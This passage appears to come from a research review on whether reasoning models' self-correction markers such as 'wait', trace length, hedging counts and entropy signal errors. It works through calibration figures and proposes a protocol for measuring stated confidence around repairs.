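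Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, measured confidence just before and just after markers such as "wait" in two models that reason about images. Confidence changed by 2 percentage points or less at 78.5% of the markers in one model and 49.0% in the other, and neither model showed a systematic drop. But they always asked about the model's eventual answer. Confidence in that answer should rise if the marker begins the repair that leads to it. A drop should appear only if they ask about the value the model had just written.

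These three studies give reasons to distrust stated confidence as a record of doubt. They can't show whether Theron's result holds for reasoning models, because none of them marks the first error in a reasoning model's trace and measures stated confidence at that point.

### What "wait" should do to a reader's belief

When a model writes "wait", the probability that the step before it was wrong depends on how often the model writes the word after errors, how often it writes it after correct steps, and how common errors are.

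Take 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. After its reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of planted errors and 25.4% of correct steps in the experiment by Kou and colleagues. At those rates, the word would follow about 74 wrong steps and 229 correct ones:

74 ÷ (74 + 229) = 24%

The word raises the chance of an error from 10% to about 24%, so three out of four such steps are still correct. Here are the results for the model before and after that training:

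| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of error after "wait" | Chance of error without "wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.1% | 19.9% | 21% | 7% |
| After training | 73.7% | 25.4% | 24% | 4% |

The model's sensitivity (d') rose, but a reader who sees the word learns only slightly more than before. The reader benefits mostly when the word is absent, because the trained model misses fewer errors.

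The chance of an error when the model says "wait" also depends on how often steps are wrong in the task. With the trained model's rates, that chance is 3% if 1% of steps are wrong and 55% if 30% are. The figures would probably be lower for natural errors, since models catch fewer of them than planted ones. If the hit rate on natural errors were 40% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, "wait" would raise a 10% chance of error to only 15%.

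A marker therefore has to be calibrated for each model, and again after further training, as Kou and colleagues also conclude. The calibration should use natural errors from the kind of problem the reader cares about. A figure of 24% would also be below all four break-even points in Theron's main experiment, so a program that inserted a low rating at every "wait" would probably do more harm than good in models like those.

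### Trace length, entropy and marker counts

Researchers also use simpler measures of a whole trace, such as its length, as signs of uncertainty. Wrong traces tend to be longer. On the four test sets in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but the lengths overlapped too much to tell whether a single answer was right.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested such signals on 74,944 answers from eight open models. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics problems, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues had earlier attributed the value of trace length to reasoning training, but Althoubi found almost the same average AUROC on MATH-500 with reasoning (0.872) and without it (0.878). Length seems to be informative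 when problems vary widely in how much work they need.

Much of the value of counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" may come from trace length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, so the count didn't help rank answers beyond what length already did. The words may still have an effect, because a "wait" that starts a check also makes the trace longer, and the adjustment removes that contribution too.

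*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controls for length, model and problem. In one of its two tasks, wrong attempts contained more hedging words per character than right ones, but the density of self-corrections did not differ significantly between them in either task. Researchers should therefore count expressions of doubt and self-corrections separately.

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) divides the number of hedging phrases in a trace, such as "not sure", by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". A trace with four hedges scores 4/(1 + 1) = 2 if it has one check and 4/(3 + 1) = 1 if it has three. Both counts grow with the length of the trace, so the ratio partly cancels out the effect of length.

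The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751 across seven models and three test sets, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.696 for trace length. Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790, so the two measures contain partly different information.

In the same study, answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Many of those traces probably belong to easy questions. The share of traces without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models show only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit hedges that were in the full trace. Pandey and colleagues fit the word lists separately for each model.

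Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and high when many tokens are about equally likely, even if they are synonyms. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that a cue to reconsider helped most when entropy was high, but entropy is an unreliable sign of error. Althoubi measured it over the answer tokens and found that its AUROC for detecting errors in a single model ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the test set. On the test set with the lowest AUROC, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. After a long trace, the entropy of the last tokens may show only how firmly the trace has settled on an answer.

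Entropy over several complete answers works better. When a model answered the same question eight times, the entropy of its answers gave an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. This method requires eight runs per question and fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. In all ten of Althoubi's within-model comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning switched on than with it off.

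Scores built from these signals also need to be calibrated for each model. When Althoubi fitted a score on Gemma-3 and applied it to OLMo-3, the calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on OLMo-3.

### Measuring confidence and repair together

A joint analysis would follow confidence through a repair and compare it with the final answer. The model shouldn't state its confidence within the trace, because Theron's experiment shows that such numbers change what comes next. Researchers can instead ask on a copy, as Cheng and colleagues did:

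1. Collect unprompted traces on problems with checkable steps, and mark the first error in each before looking for repairs.
2. Copy each trace up to three points: just before the error, just after it, and just after the replacement. If there is no repair, use a point the same distance after the error.
3. At the end of each copy, ask for the chance that the latest version of every step is correct, and calculate the stated value from the probabilities of the possible replies.
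4. Do the same around correct steps at the same position in other traces for the same problem, including steps that the model questioned needlessly.
5. Let the original traces finish, and record whether each final answer is right.

The first two measurements, together with the presence or absence of a repair, give four outcomes:

| Confidence at the error | Repair | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
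| falls | yes | the model registers the error and acts on it |
| falls | no | monitoring without control |
| stays the same | yes | the repair depends on information missing from the stated number, or on a habit of checking |
| stays the same | no | the model misses the error, as far as either measure can show |

The third measurement shows whether confidence after a repair is justified. Suppose 100 repaired traces average 90% confidence after the replacement, but only 70 end in the right answer. The model is then overconfident by 20 points, plus or minus about 9 points of sampling error. If it is well calibrated on error-free traces for the same problems, the repairs have restored its confidence without fully restoring its accuracy.

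A rise in confidence after a repair means little without a comparison. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that one vision-language model's confidence in its eventual answer grew at a similar rate in right and wrong traces. Confidence can also rise suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the largest single-step rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A repair that happens to fall near this jump would seem to have raised confidence, so researchers should compare successful and failed repairs at similar distances from the jump.

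The analysis can then test whether repairs help predict final accuracy once stated confidence is known. Researchers would take errors of the same type, made with similar stated confidence (say 90% to 100%), and compare final accuracy with and without a repair. If 60% of the repaired traces and 10% of the others end correctly, repair predicts the outcome much better than stated confidence does. If the two rates are close, either repairs seldom succeed or the model corrects its other errors silently, and researchers could determine which by coding the text.
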